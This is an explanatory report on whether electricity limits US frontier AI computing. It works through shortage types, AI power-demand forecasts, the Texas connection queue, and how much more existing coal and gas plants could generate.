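# Is electricity the binding constraint on frontier AI computing? The evidence from power plant utilisation, coal retirements and power contracts

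## What would it mean for electricity to limit AI computing?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models run on specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. The chips and the servers, network equipment and cooling systems around them draw electricity day and night. Frontier compute is the computing capacity used to train and run the most capable models. Many people in the AI and energy industries think electricity now limits how much frontier compute anyone can build, especially in the United States. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity supply is "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity.

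Other writers dispute this, each for a different reason. In *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, Gillett (2026) accepts that the availability of electricity is the main bottleneck, but attributes it to the difficulty of connecting new data centres and power plants to the grid rather than to a national shortage of energy. In *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, expected power problems to add months rather than years to construction. Some of this disagreement is about facts, and some arises because people use the word "power" for four different things.

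### When a constraint binds

An input is the binding constraint when more of it would give more output at once, while more of any other input would give none. Suppose a company owns chips that would draw 1 gigawatt (GW, a billion watts) if all of them ran. It has buildings for 0.8 GW of them and grid connections for 0.5 GW. For a sense of scale, Gillett puts the peak draw of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at 1.2 GW. The computing that the company can actually run is the smallest of the three amounts:

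running capacity = min(1.0, 0.8, 0.5) = 0.5 GW

The grid connection is the binding constraint. Another 0.1 GW of connection would let the company switch on 0.1 GW of chips that it already owns and has room for, while another 0.1 GW of buildings or chips would add nothing. Once the connection reaches 0.8 GW, the buildings become the binding constraint, so a larger connection alone could add at most 0.3 GW of running chips.

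Economists call the value of one more unit of an input its shadow price, which can be very different from the price on the bill. In a 2024 forum discussion, a commenter guessed that an H100, then the standard AI chip, made by Nvidia, cost about $40,000, lost about $8,000 of its value each year, and used about $1,800 of electricity a year at Texan industrial rates. An H100 that is switched off for lack of power still loses the $8,000. If a running chip earns enough to cover both costs, about $9,800 a year, its owner would do better to pay five times the ordinary electricity price than to leave it off.

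An input can also be slow, costly and frustrating to obtain without being a binding constraint, like the buildings in the example. The idea of looking for the few constraints that do bind comes from development economics. McCulloch and Zileviciute (2017) reviewed 55 studies that had applied it in *Is Electricity Supply a Binding Constraint to Economic Growth in Developing Countries?* More than 40 percent of the studies identified electricity as a binding constraint. Yet Tanzania's economy grew by more than 7 percent a year for several years with an electrification rate of 24 percent, so even a severe lack of electricity need not be what holds growth back. McCulloch and Zileviciute also make a point that applies to AI, which is that growth raises demand for electricity, so a shortage may result from a boom as well as slow it.

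An outsider can look for four signals of a binding constraint, which *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) adapts from *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008). The shadow price of the input is high. Investment or output rises when more of the input becomes available. Firms go to trouble and expense to get round the shortage. Activities that need little of the input do better than those that need a lot.

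Ordinary electricity prices are a poor guide to the first of these signals. Santos and Hani use electricity as an example of this problem, since the observed price does not reflect real scarcity where governments subsidise tariffs or outages are common. Prices can also hide scarcity in the United States, because regulators set many tariffs and a utility that lacks room for a new customer usually makes the customer wait instead of raising the price. Epoch AI points out that American electricity prices, after inflation, barely moved over twenty years, and infers that weak demand, more than an inability to build, kept supply flat. That inference is reasonable for the past, but flat prices would not reveal a queue for connections today.

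### Power, energy and the Hoover Dam

Power is the rate at which a plant produces electricity, or a customer uses it, at a given moment, and energy is the total produced or used over a period. A generator of 1 megawatt (MW, a thousandth of a gigawatt) running at full output for one hour produces 1 megawatt-hour, as the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) explains in *What is the difference between electric generation capacity and electricity generation?* A million megawatt-hours make a terawatt-hour (TWh), the usual unit for a country or a large plant over a year.

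The Hoover Dam shows how the two come apart. According to the reference article *Capacity factor*, the dam has a nameplate capacity, meaning the manufacturer's figure for the most power it can produce, of 2,080 MW. At that output through all 8,760 hours of a year it would generate 18.2 TWh. Its actual average is 4.2 TWh, and 4.2 divided by 18.2 is 23 percent. This percentage is the dam's capacity factor, or utilisation rate. (In its published capacity factors EIA divides by summer capacity, which comes from a performance test and differs somewhat from nameplate.)

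The river limits how much energy the dam can produce, and annual output has ranged from 2.6 TWh in 1956 to 10.3 TWh in 1984. But operators can hold water back and release it when demand is highest, such as on a hot afternoon when many air conditioners are running. With enough water behind it, the dam can then supply about four times its average output of 480 MW. The 77 percent of capacity that goes unused on average therefore helps meet peak demand, but it could add almost nothing to the energy the dam produces over a year.

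A gas plant with the same 23 percent capacity factor can generate more, because its operator can burn more gas, but its spare capacity varies by hour. EIA's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States* describes plants with a capacity factor of 70 percent or more as base-load, and those below about 15 percent as peaking plants, which operators keep for the few hours of highest demand. Many combined-cycle plants, efficient gas plants that also make power from their turbines' waste heat, fall in between. A peaking plant at 10 percent is idle most of the year but may have no spare capacity in the hours of highest demand. Supply has to match demand at every moment, so planners build for peak demand, the highest power that customers draw in a period, plus a margin.

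### Four shortages that all go by the name of power

A country can run short of annual energy, meaning its plants already produce about as much over the year as fuel, water, weather and maintenance allow. More computing then requires either new plants or less electricity for other users.

Much more commonly, a grid has energy to spare over the year but runs short of capacity at peak. Data centres that run around the clock add to demand at the peak as well as in every other hour. New plants or batteries can fill the gap, and so can curtailment, in which a data centre cuts its draw from the grid for some hours. McEntush (2026) reports in *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait*, an article for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that Texas regulators approved a 760 MW campus beside a gas plant provided that it could cut its use, or switch to backup power, within 30 minutes of a call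 from the grid operator. That condition makes sense for shortages in a small number of hours, but it would do almost nothing for a shortage of annual energy.

Delivering electricity to the site is a separate problem. Electricity may be plentiful a hundred miles away while the lines and substations near the data centre are full, or while the grid operator is still studying the connection request. Engineers call the process of studying, approving and equipping a connection "interconnection". Gillett reports that the median wait for a new power plant rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months by 2023. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* cites the International Energy Agency's finding that renewable plants take one to five years to complete and that transmission works can take three to five times longer. In Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI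 bottleneck*, Juan Arismendi-Zambrano, a finance scholar at University College Dublin, attributes the shortage less to an absolute lack of electricity than to local bottlenecks, which arise because large data centres are built so quickly.

The last kind of shortage is of equipment at the data centre itself, which building more power stations would not fix. A data centre needs transformers to lower the voltage, switchgear to distribute the current, and cooling to remove the heat. Okaz's *الرقائق.. تصطدم بجدار الكهرباء*, a Saudi newspaper report on an analysis by the bank Morgan Stanley, says that a company may own thousands of processors and still be unable to run them if the grid connection is late or if cooling and supporting equipment are missing.

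Headlines often confuse these kinds of shortage. The tenfold gap reported in TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* is the approximate ratio of two growth rates, not of demand to supply. According to figures from the insurance broker Howden, American data centre demand has grown by 19 percent a year since 2000 and the grid by 2 percent. The same article puts data centres at roughly 5 percent of the grid in 2025, so the figures show rapid growth in a small part of demand and do not measure any of the four kinds of shortage.

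One kind of limit can also look like another. A utility that lacks capacity at peak may refuse or delay a new connection. The data centre developer sees a connection problem, although the cause is a lack of power plants.

### The forum argument of 2024

An early version of the debate took place on internet forums, where participants were already talking about different shortages. A June 2024 post, which The Nonlinear Library read aloud as a podcast, tested the rumour that electricity generation was holding up data centres. It assumed that 5 million H100s a year would go into service in the United States from 2024 to 2026, or 15 million in all. Each chip draws 0.7 kilowatts (kW), but the post allowed 2 kW per chip to include servers, cooling and other equipment. The total was 30 gigawatts (GW), or 6 percent of the American electricity supply, which the post put at about 500 GW.

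The post's argument depended on the claim that owners of such expensive chips will run them at every possible hour, so each chip adds to the grid's peak and requires new plants. A gas plant takes two to three years to build. To avoid a shortfall by the end of 2026, work on about 30 GW of plants would have had to begin in January 2024, and the most the United States had ever built in a year was only a little over 40 GW. The post concluded that the rumour was quite reasonable and possibly an understatement.

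The allowance of 2 kW is reasonable. Epoch AI multiplies the rated power of AI chips by 2.5 to cover everything around them, which gives 1.75 kW for an H100.

The first commenter to reply objected that 500 GW is average output, whereas installed capacity exceeds 1,000 GW, so existing plants could serve a lot of new demand if data centres agreed to shut down during infrequent peaks in load. People who repeat this objection tend to omit the commenter's caveat that some of the capacity consists of peaking plants or old plants, which are inefficient and which regulations may allow to run for only a limited number of hours a year.

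The objection looks much the same with newer data. EIA reports net generation of 4,429 TWh for 2025, an average of 506 GW, against 1,281 GW of capacity at the end of that year. AI could not draw on all of the 775 GW difference. A quarter of the capacity is renewables other than hydropower, mostly wind and solar, whose output depends on the weather. Hydropower depends on the supply of water. Extra output would have to come from gas and coal plants, which make up 53 percent of capacity, or about 680 GW.

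In another 2024 thread, a commenter claimed that running existing plants more could supply AI with over 20 percent of current US electricity. On the 2025 figures, that would be nearly 900 TWh a year, or about 100 GW on average. High prices would push other users of natural gas to conserve, which would free up fuel, and power stations could stretch their coal with wood or farm residues. This claim concerns annual energy; for peak hours, the commenter proposed starting backup generators at places such as hospitals whenever the price rose high enough.

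The original post compared AI's needs with average output but drew a conclusion about peak capacity. The reply was right to distinguish the two, but it did not refute the conclusion. Whether plants have spare capacity at peak depends on how many can run in those hours and whether data centres will switch off. The participants said little about how the electricity would reach the site, though one had heard that some popular data centre cities were approving fewer projects because of worries about the grid.

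### What each kind of shortage would look like

Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, describes the method as working out what the evidence must show if a given model of the economy is the relevant one. The table applies this method to three accounts of AI's electricity problem. "Generation shortage" covers shortages of both annual energy and capacity at peak demand. "No electricity shortage" means that something else, such as chips or money, limits the total amount of AI computing, even if electricity is expensive and inconvenient to arrange.

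| Observation | Generation shortage | Connection shortage | No electricity shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant utilisation | Gas and coal plants run close to their practical limits, all year or at least in the hours of highest demand | Plants have output to spare, even in busy hours, while data centres in the region wait | Utilisation moves with fuel prices and weather, and plants have room left |
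| Coal closures | Owners cancel or postpone closures because the plants now earn money | Unprofitable plants still close, though developers may want the sites for their grid connections | Closures go on as age and cost dictate |
| Power contracts and plant purchases | Buyers pay well above past prices for output anywhere on the same grid, and finance new plants | Buyers pay extra for a particular place or an early date, and build generation on their own sites | Buyers sign at ordinary prices, for price certainty or clean-energy targets |
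| Chips in storage | Chips wait for power where plants have nothing left to give at peak | Chips wait for power where plants have output to spare | No chips wait for power; delays come from chip supply, buildings or finance |

Low utilisation over a whole year would be strong evidence against a shortage of annual energy, but not against a peak shortage or a connection shortage, since plants could stand idle most of the time in either case. Hourly figures are more useful, because if gas plants in a region had output to spare on the hottest afternoon of the year, it would be hard to argue that the region was short of generation.

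Coal closures are less useful for distinguishing between the accounts. An owner may cancel a closure because capacity is scarce or because gas is expensive. Some plants also stay open because the US Department of Energy has issued 202(c) orders, which are renewable emergency orders that keep a plant available for up to 90 days at a time. Such an order is much weaker evidence of what the plant is worth to anyone than of what officials fear.

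Long power contracts are consistent with all three accounts. McEntush describes how Amazon bought electricity over the past decade. It found a utility with spare network capacity, signed up as a large customer, and then entered long-term contracts that matched its use on paper. Many of these deals were purely financial, and Amazon signed them when grid connections were easy to get. The number of contracts therefore proves little, so the details to examine are the price, the location and whether the deal leads to a new plant being built.

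Buying a power plant is a stronger step but an ambiguous one, because the buyer gets both the plant's output and its place on the grid. Electricity flows along every available path, so, as McEntush notes, buying from one plant does not reserve a route to the buyer's building. A company short only of connections would gain little from a distant plant but a good deal from land next to one. On-site power, generated at the data centre for its own use, is similarly ambiguous because it both avoids the queue for the grid and adds generation. It suggests that connections are the constraint only where other plants nearby have spare capacity.

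Chips that sit in storage because there is no electricity to run them come closest to meeting the definition of a binding constraint. The third account is false for the company that owns them at that time. Telling a generation shortage from a connection shortage still requires knowing how heavily the region's power plants were running during the same hours, and checking that the site wasn't instead missing a transformer or a cooling system.

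A stockpile of chips waiting for power is evidence that electricity limits computing, but the lack of a stockpile is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. A company that expects only 0.5 GW of electricity connections will order only enough chips to use 0.5 GW, so no chips will pile up even though connections limit its computing the whole time. One company's idle chips also don't settle the question for the industry. If a competitor has spare connections and cannot get enough chips, it could run the idle chips at once, so the industry's total is limited partly by which companies hold the chips.

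## How much power does AI computing need, and how fast is the need growing?

If every AI chip that the main manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 ran at full load, the data centres housing them would draw about 30 GW. For comparison, Epoch AI puts peak electricity demand at about 31 GW in New York State and 19 GW in the Netherlands.

Chip companies do not consistently publish their sales, so researchers have to piece the numbers together from earnings reports, analysts' estimates and the press. They multiply the number of each chip by its rated power, which is roughly the most it can draw for long, and then by Epoch AI's overhead multiplier of 2.5, which comes from Nvidia's GB200 system. For each kilowatt that goes to the GPUs (graphics processing units, the main kind of AI chip), the rest of the server needs another 0.53 kW. Network switches and other computing equipment raise the total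 by 14 percent, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses raise it by a further 40 percent:

1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44

GPUs therefore take about 40 percent of a frontier site's power, according to Epoch AI. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* puts the share higher, at 50 to 60 percent, for the largest cloud companies' data centres. The two figures may be compatible, because Epoch AI's describes a site at its peak and Ritchie's describes energy use. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that cooling and losses add only 14.5 percent at AI sites on average over a year. Using 1.145 instead of 1.4 for this overhead raises the GPUs' share to 50 percent.

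The estimate has other weak points. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips on delivery, when they may not yet be installed, and doesn't subtract retired ones. Most of its sales estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Some published power figures may also leave out the multiplier. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the power needed by the world's AI hardware at "over 10 gigawatts". That is close to 12 GW, which is 30 GW divided by the 2.5 multiplier, so it probably covers the chips alone.

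About 72 percent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If power is proportional to computing capacity, the American share of the 30 GW is about 22 GW.

Actual use is lower because chips do not always run at full load. Smith and colleagues assume that in 2030 servers will be busy 80 percent of the time when training models but only 20 percent of the time when doing inference, which means running finished models to answer users. Companies need enough servers for peak demand, and many of them idle for the rest of the day at about a fifth of their rated power. With a fifth of server power going to training, these assumptions imply an average draw of no more than 46 percent of the rating. If the proportion was similar in 2025, 22 GW of American AI capacity would have used around 10 GW on average, or 2 percent of the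 country's electricity. Smith and colleagues got the low inference figure from industry experts and found no measurements to verify it.

### All data centres, AI data centres and frontier training

Most of the electricity that data centres used in 2024 went to work other than frontier AI. Smith and colleagues estimate that all American data centres, including those that run AI, websites, company records and video, used 192 TWh that year, an average of 22 GW. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a forecast that the electricity industry's research institute prepared with Epoch AI, puts the power demand of the largest frontier training runs of that time at 100 to 150 MW each. A 150 MW run that lasts 100 days uses 0.36 TWh, less than 0.2 percent of what American data centres used in 2024.

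The three quantities also grow at very different rates. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, writes that data centre power requirements have been roughly doubling every year. In context this refers to AI data centres, and it follows from a similar doubling in the power of frontier training runs. Smith and colleagues estimate that total data centre use grew more slowly, by 14 percent in 2024 and 22 percent in 2025. If total use doubled every year from 192 TWh in 2024, it would reach about 12,300 TWh in 2030, nearly three times what all American power plants generated in 2025. Applying the 22 percent rate to frontier training would understate its growth, because a 150 MW training run would then need only 0.4 GW in 2030, although Epoch AI already lists a single AI site of about 1.1 GW.

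Frontier computing includes both training and running the models, so it is larger than any one training run but smaller than all AI computing. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its computing capacity over time as electrical power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. In 2025 it split its capacity about equally between research and serving users.

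The same source's estimates put the combined computing capacity of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's frontier lab and SpaceXAI at the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. If all five used as much power per unit of computing as OpenAI did, they would have needed nearly 7 GW. This figure is rough because they use different chips, but it suggests that most of the world's 30 GW was used outside these labs, for example by cloud customers or for social networks' recommendation systems.

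### The forecast of August 2025

EPRI worked out the future power of a training run from three trends. The amount of computation in the largest runs had grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. More efficient hardware reduces the power needed for a given amount of computation, and EPRI expected efficiency to improve by 33 to 52 percent a year. Spreading a run over more days also lowers its peak power, and EPRI expected durations to grow by 10 to 20 percent a year. Growth in power is then growth in computation divided by the other two:

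- with slow gains in efficiency and duration, 4.2 ÷ (1.33 × 1.10) = 2.9 times a year
- with fast gains, 4.2 ÷ (1.52 × 1.20) = 2.3 times a year

In a simulation that also varied the growth of computation, the power needed per run grew by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year, with a central estimate of 2.6. At these rates, it would rise from about 100 MW in early 2025 to 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030, though EPRI thought the upper end was less likely to be achievable.

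The central estimate is higher than the historical growth rate of about 2.2 times a year, mainly because of its assumption about the length of training runs. Runs had been getting 25 to 50 percent longer each year and were already close to 100 days. At 26 percent a year, they would reach 400 days in six years. A competitor could then start later, use better chips and methods, and finish on the same day with a better model. Once developers stop lengthening runs, they need more chips at once to keep increasing computation. EPRI acknowledges that they could also choose to increase computation more slowly, in which case power demand would grow more slowly too.

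To project US AI capacity in 2030, EPRI started from 10 GW worldwide and assumed that half was in the United States. Extending the recent trend in installed chips gave 60 GW, and an aggressive expansion of chip production gave 70 GW. If the largest cloud companies kept increasing their investment by 40 percent a year, capacity would reach 50 GW. If investment grew by only 5 percent a year, as Bloomberg Intelligence expected, it would reach 30 GW. EPRI summarised the growth as 5 GW to more than 50 GW, and said it was unclear whether suppliers could provide that much power.

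EPRI's starting point of 5 GW is already out of date. The 22 GW implied by chip sales at the end of 2025 is more than four times as high, partly because EPRI used a smaller American share and allowed about 1.5 kW per H100 instead of 1.75 kW. With the newer assumptions, EPRI's figure becomes roughly 8 GW, so most of the difference comes from chips sold since. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) forecast that AI data centres would need about 21 GW worldwide in 2025, which also looks low.

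Ostrovsky now says that American AI data centres could reach 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues. Reaching that from 22 GW would require growth of 36 percent a year, much slower than the recent pace. The computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in hardware efficiency at roughly 40 percent a year. Dividing 2.5 by 1.4 suggests that the power needed by new chips has been growing about 1.8-fold a year. If the American total grew at that rate, it would pass 100 GW in 2028.

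Nobody can check the forecast for training runs in the same way, because developers do not always disclose enough to estimate a run's power. Epoch AI's summary of its research still lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known run. Ostrovsky expects that a frontier run could need 10 GW by the end of the decade, more than the roughly 7 GW capacity of the largest American power plant. A run of that size could be split across sites. Google has already trained a model across several metropolitan areas, and researchers at Epoch AI have outlined a 10 GW run across a dozen sites. It would need the same total power, but no single utility would have to supply all of it.

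| | Recent level in the United States | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 192 TWh in 2024, an average of 22 GW (Smith and colleagues) | 649 TWh, an average of 74 GW (Smith and colleagues) |
| AI data centres, at full load | 5 GW in mid-2025 (EPRI); about 22 GW at the end of 2025, from chip sales | Over 50 GW (EPRI); up to 100 GW (Ostrovsky) |
| One frontier training run, at its peak | 0.10–0.15 GW in 2025 (EPRI) | 4–16 GW (EPRI); 10 GW (Ostrovsky) |

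### What official forecasters expect

Smith and colleagues also base their forecast on equipment. They use shipments to estimate how many servers and chips are in service, multiply by average power draw, and add cooling and losses. In their central case, American data centres use 29 percent more electricity in 2026 than in 2025, and 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8 percent of the country's electricity. AI servers account for 55 percent of the 2030 figure before cooling.

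Combining all the low assumptions gives 521 TWh, and combining all the high ones gives 843 TWh. The largest single uncertainty is how heavily the servers are used. If inference servers are busy 30 percent of the time instead of 20, and draw more power when idle, the total rises to 782 TWh with the same equipment. The country would then need more fuel and more electricity generation over the year, but not larger grid connections.

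The International Energy Agency, using similar methods in early 2025, expected only about 430 TWh in 2030. Smith and colleagues attribute such differences to assumptions about chip shipments, which analysts often revise. Analysts have cut their forecasts of the number of chips shipped in 2030 by as much as half but raised their forecasts of chip revenue, because manufacturers are selling fewer but larger and more powerful chips. EPRI's February 2026 update gives a range of roughly 390 to 800 TWh.

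The EIA expects record American electricity demand in both 2026 and 2027, mainly because of data centres. McDonnell (2026), in *US power demand to hit new highs on data center buildout*, reports that the agency lowered its outlook for Texas after the governor's moratorium on data centre construction.

Smith and colleagues leave limits on grid power out of their model, so 649 TWh is what the equipment would use if all of it could run. These figures do not show that the power will be available. The chip forecasts they rely on do account for the limited supply of silicon dies, which manufacturers use to make AI chips.

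Data centres will also have to compete with other users for electricity. Smith and colleagues compare the 649 TWh with the forecast of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, and find that other demand would grow by 926 TWh between 2024 and 2030, twice as much as demand from data centres. This holds only if NERC's total includes the same number of data centres as theirs. If it includes more, some of the 926 TWh is data centre demand, including demand from projects that developers may never build.

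### Why the queue in Texas is so long

In February 2025 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had requests to connect 99 GW of new demand, up from 41 GW a year earlier. Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, reports that data centres accounted for 41 GW of the 99, and hydrogen plants, other industry and cryptocurrency miners for much of the rest. The queue has since grown to about 474 GW, more than five times the record peak demand ERCOT set in 2023.

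Almost nobody expects to build everything in the Texas queue for grid connections. Smith and colleagues estimate that all the data centres in the United States will need 148 GW of grid connections in 2030, which is less than a third of the Texas queue.

A developer that needs one site has good reason to apply for several. It does not know which utility will offer the earliest connection date, and a place in the queue is worth having even if it is never used. Each utility records the full request and cannot easily tell whether others have recorded the same project. Some applicants have land but no customer, and hope to sell the site to an AI company once the connection looks certain. As the queue gets longer, developers have more reason to apply early and to several utilities, so the total power requested can rise even when nobody plans any more computing.

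Projects that are built also use less power than their developers request. A request covers the site's highest possible draw plus a safety margin, and Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use only about half of their connection capacity on average. Suppose a developer requests 1 GW in each of three places and a land speculator requests another 1 GW nearby. The queues then contain 4 GW of requests. If the developer builds one campus and the speculator finds no buyer, average demand is about 0.5 GW.

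Queue length is a nearly useless measure of how much power AI needs. Long queues are still a problem for the companies waiting in them, because engineers have to study speculative requests along with serious ones.

### Lovins's case for doubt

Amory Lovins, a long-standing advocate of energy efficiency, argued in May 2025 that the industry was repeating an old mistake. In 1999 the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020. Officials believed it, and investors lost money on hundreds of unneeded power plants. Data centres used under 5 percent of the nation's electricity in 2024.

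Lovins saw little sign of an AI boom in national figures. American grid electricity use fell in 2023 and rose by 2 percent in 2024, while data centres' share rose from 4.4 to 4.5 percent. He thought forecasters were extrapolating from a few places such as Northern Virginia, and that companies would never build many of the sites they had proposed. He also thought efficiency, which he said was improving fourfold each year, could hold down demand. If he was right, utilities might spend hundreds of billions of dollars on plants for customers who never arrived, and pass the cost on to everyone else.

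Lovins's account of demand has not held up well. OpenAI's capacity tripled in 2025, and if Smith and colleagues are right, growth in data centre power use has accelerated from 14 percent in 2024 to 29 percent in 2026. Lovins cited an estimate that AI would use 11 percent of the world's data centre power in 2025, which is only about 5 GW on EPRI's figure of 47 GW for all data centres in 2024. To use that little, the 30 GW of AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would have to run at an average of a sixth of their full load.

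Efficiency has improved quickly, but companies have used the gains to do more computing. The easiest savings have also already been made. *AI data center energy in 2026* (Mytton, 2026) points out that earlier improvements came partly from moving work out of inefficient company server rooms into modern cloud data centres, and AI companies start in modern data centres. Cooling and losses at AI sites add only 14.5 percent to the electricity used for computing, so eliminating them would cut total use by less than 13 percent.

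Lovins's doubts about announced projects have held up better. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's Stargate programme had 0.3 GW operating by April 2026, out of more than 9 GW projected by 2029, although six more American sites were under construction. His warning about financial risk applies even if demand is high today. Utilities pay for power plants over decades, whereas Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers last five years, so other customers could be left with the bill. Lovins wants regulators to make developers guarantee their payments with bonds or insurance.

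### How much the United States may add from 2027 to 2030

In the central case of Smith and colleagues, the average power use of all American data centres rises from about 34 GW in 2026 to 74 GW in 2030, an increase of 40 GW, or nearly 350 TWh a year. The increase is 25 GW in their low case and 62 GW in their high case. If data centres use an average of 50 percent of their connected capacity, the central case requires about 79 GW of new connections.

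Demand at the grid's peak should fall between data centres' average demand and the full size of their connections, or 40 to 80 GW, unless they agree to use less power at those times. The AI forecasts are consistent with this range. If American AI capacity reaches 100 GW in 2030, roughly 60 to 70 GW would come after 2026, depending on how much companies add in 2026. Weak investment would put the increase a little below the range. EPRI calculated that investment at the 2025 level would pay for about 10 GW of AI capacity a year worldwide, or 13 GW a year by 2030 if investment grew 5 percent annually. With a 72 percent share, the United States would add about 30 to 37 GW from 2027 to 2030.

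A reasonable plan would therefore assume that American data centres will add 40 to 80 GW of peak demand from 2027 through 2030, or 10 to 20 GW a year, including demand met by on-site plants.

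## How much more could existing gas and coal plants generate?

In 2025, American coal plants produced a little under half of what they could have. If they had run as hard as in the late 1990s, they would have supplied about 28 GW more on average, and efficient gas plants could have added a similar amount. In their central case, Smith and colleagues project that the average power use of all American data centres will rise by 40 GW between 2026 and 2030. The unused generation is large compared with that growth, although old equipment, fuel deliveries and distance make some of it unusable.

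### How hard the plants run now

Grid operators generally run the cheapest plants first and add more expensive ones as demand rises. A plant's capacity factor therefore depends on both electricity demand and how its fuel costs compare with those of other plants.

Coal was usually the cheaper fuel until about 2008. EIA's *Electric Power Annual 2007* puts the coal fleet's average capacity factor between 65 and 72 percent in every year from 1996 to 2003. Combined-cycle gas plants averaged only 33.5 percent in 2003. On grids with both, operators typically used gas only after making full use of coal, according to EIA's *Average utilization for natural gas combined-cycle plants exceeded coal plants in 2015* (2016). Gas then became much cheaper, and by 2015 the combined-cycle average had reached 56 percent, just above coal's 55 percent. Nearly half of all coal plants had capacity factors above 70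 percent in 2005, but fewer than one in five did in 2015.

EIA's *Natural gas combined-cycle power plants increased utilization with improved technology* (2023) reports that average utilisation of combined-cycle plants rose from 40 percent in 2008 to 57 percent in 2022. Nearly all of that rise came before 2016. For 2025, the trade magazine North American Clean Energy cites EIA figures of 48.7 percent for coal and 58.4 percent for "natural gas". The gas figure almost certainly refers to combined-cycle plants, because the average for all gas plants would be only about 40 percent.

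Coal plant utilisation has changed more in the past two years. Argus Media (2025) reports that the coal fleet ran at an average of just under 42 percent of capacity from January to July 2024 and 49 percent in the same months of 2025. From January to May 2026, coal plants generated 257 TWh, according to North American Clean Energy. This is an average of 71 GW, or about 42 percent of the fleet's capacity of roughly 170 GW. It is not comparable with the 48.7 percent for the whole of 2025, because these five months include the mild spring but none of the summer. In May alone, coal plants ran at about 36 percent of capacity and generated slightly less electricity than solar panels.

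The remaining gas plants are mostly simple gas turbines, which owners tend to use as peaking plants, and steam units, which burn gas to boil water. In 2015 turbines made up 28 percent of gas-fired capacity and steam units 17 percent. Many steam units are old and inefficient, and they account for 76 percent of the gas capacity that owners plan to retire in 2026 (EIA 2026).

Peaking plants are idle nearly all the time. Nenni's *AI data centers are forcing dirty 'peaker' power plants back into service*, a forum copy of a Reuters report, cites a US Government Accountability Office estimate that they have 19 percent of the country's generating capacity but produce 3 percent of its electricity. American plants as a whole generated about 39.5 percent of their maximum possible output in 2025, which implies roughly 6 percent for peaking plants (39.5 × 3 ÷ 19).

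| Plant type | Earlier capacity factors | Latest capacity factor |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 72% in 2003, 55% in 2015 | 48.7% in 2025; about 42% in January–May 2026 |
| Combined-cycle gas | 40% in 2008, 57% in 2022 | 58.4% in 2025 |
| Peaking plants and gas steam units | 12% in 2003, for both together | About 6% for peaking plants alone |

### Calculating the spare energy

The extra power that a group of plants could supply, averaged over a year, is:

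extra average power = capacity × (attainable factor − present factor)

EIA's *Planned retirements of U.S. coal-fired electric-generating capacity to increase in 2025* (2025) equates 8.1 GW with 4.7 percent of the coal fleet at the end of 2024, which makes the fleet about 172 GW. The attainable factor is a matter of judgement. A reasonable choice is 65 percent, the bottom of the range that the fleet averaged from 1996 to 2003. With the 2024 factor of 42 percent, the result is:

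172 × (0.65 − 0.42) = 40 GW, or 347 TWh a year

That estimate is now too high, because coal plants ran harder in 2025. Owners also retired 2.6 GW during the year, according to EIA (2026), which left about 170 GW:

170 × (0.65 − 0.487) = 28 GW, or 243 TWh a year

For combined-cycle gas, EIA gives a capacity of 259.9 GW at the end of 2020. Owners have added plants since, such as one that partly replaced a coal plant in Utah, so the true figure is somewhat higher. Choosing an attainable factor is harder here, because the fleet has never averaged much more than it does now. Many individual plants ran at between 50 and 80 percent in 2015, so an average of 70 percent for the whole fleet is an optimistic assumption. At 70 percent:

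260 × (0.70 − 0.584) = 30 GW, or 264 TWh a year

Coal and combined-cycle gas plants together could then supply another 58 GW on average, or about 507 TWh a year. This is 11 percent of what all American plants generated in 2025, roughly half the share that a commenter claimed in the 2024 forum debate. The extra output would still cover the 40 GW increase in data centres' average use by 2030, and nearly cover the 62 GW increase in Smith and colleagues' high case.

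Peaking plants have about 243 GW of capacity, and raising their average output from 6 to 15 percent of that could in principle add 22 GW. But they are expensive to run and many face emissions limits, so it is safer to leave them out of the total.

Other customers also want this energy. Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026) reports EIA's forecast that American electricity use will rise from 4,195 TWh in 2025 to 4,397 TWh in 2027. The 507 TWh would cover that increase of 202 TWh more than twice over, without any new power plants. But Smith and colleagues' comparison with NERC's forecast implies that demand other than data centres could grow by 926 TWh between 2024 and 2030, so the country would need many new plants even if every existing one generated more.

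### What reduces the total

Maintenance and breakdowns prevent any plant from running at full output all year. Even nuclear plants, which operators run almost continuously because their fuel is cheap, averaged 91 percent of capacity in 2025. If coal and combined-cycle plants could match that, their spare output would average 157 GW instead of 58 GW. The 58 GW estimate assumes capacity factors of 65 and 70 percent, which already leave plenty of time for repairs, so subtracting outages from it would count them twice.

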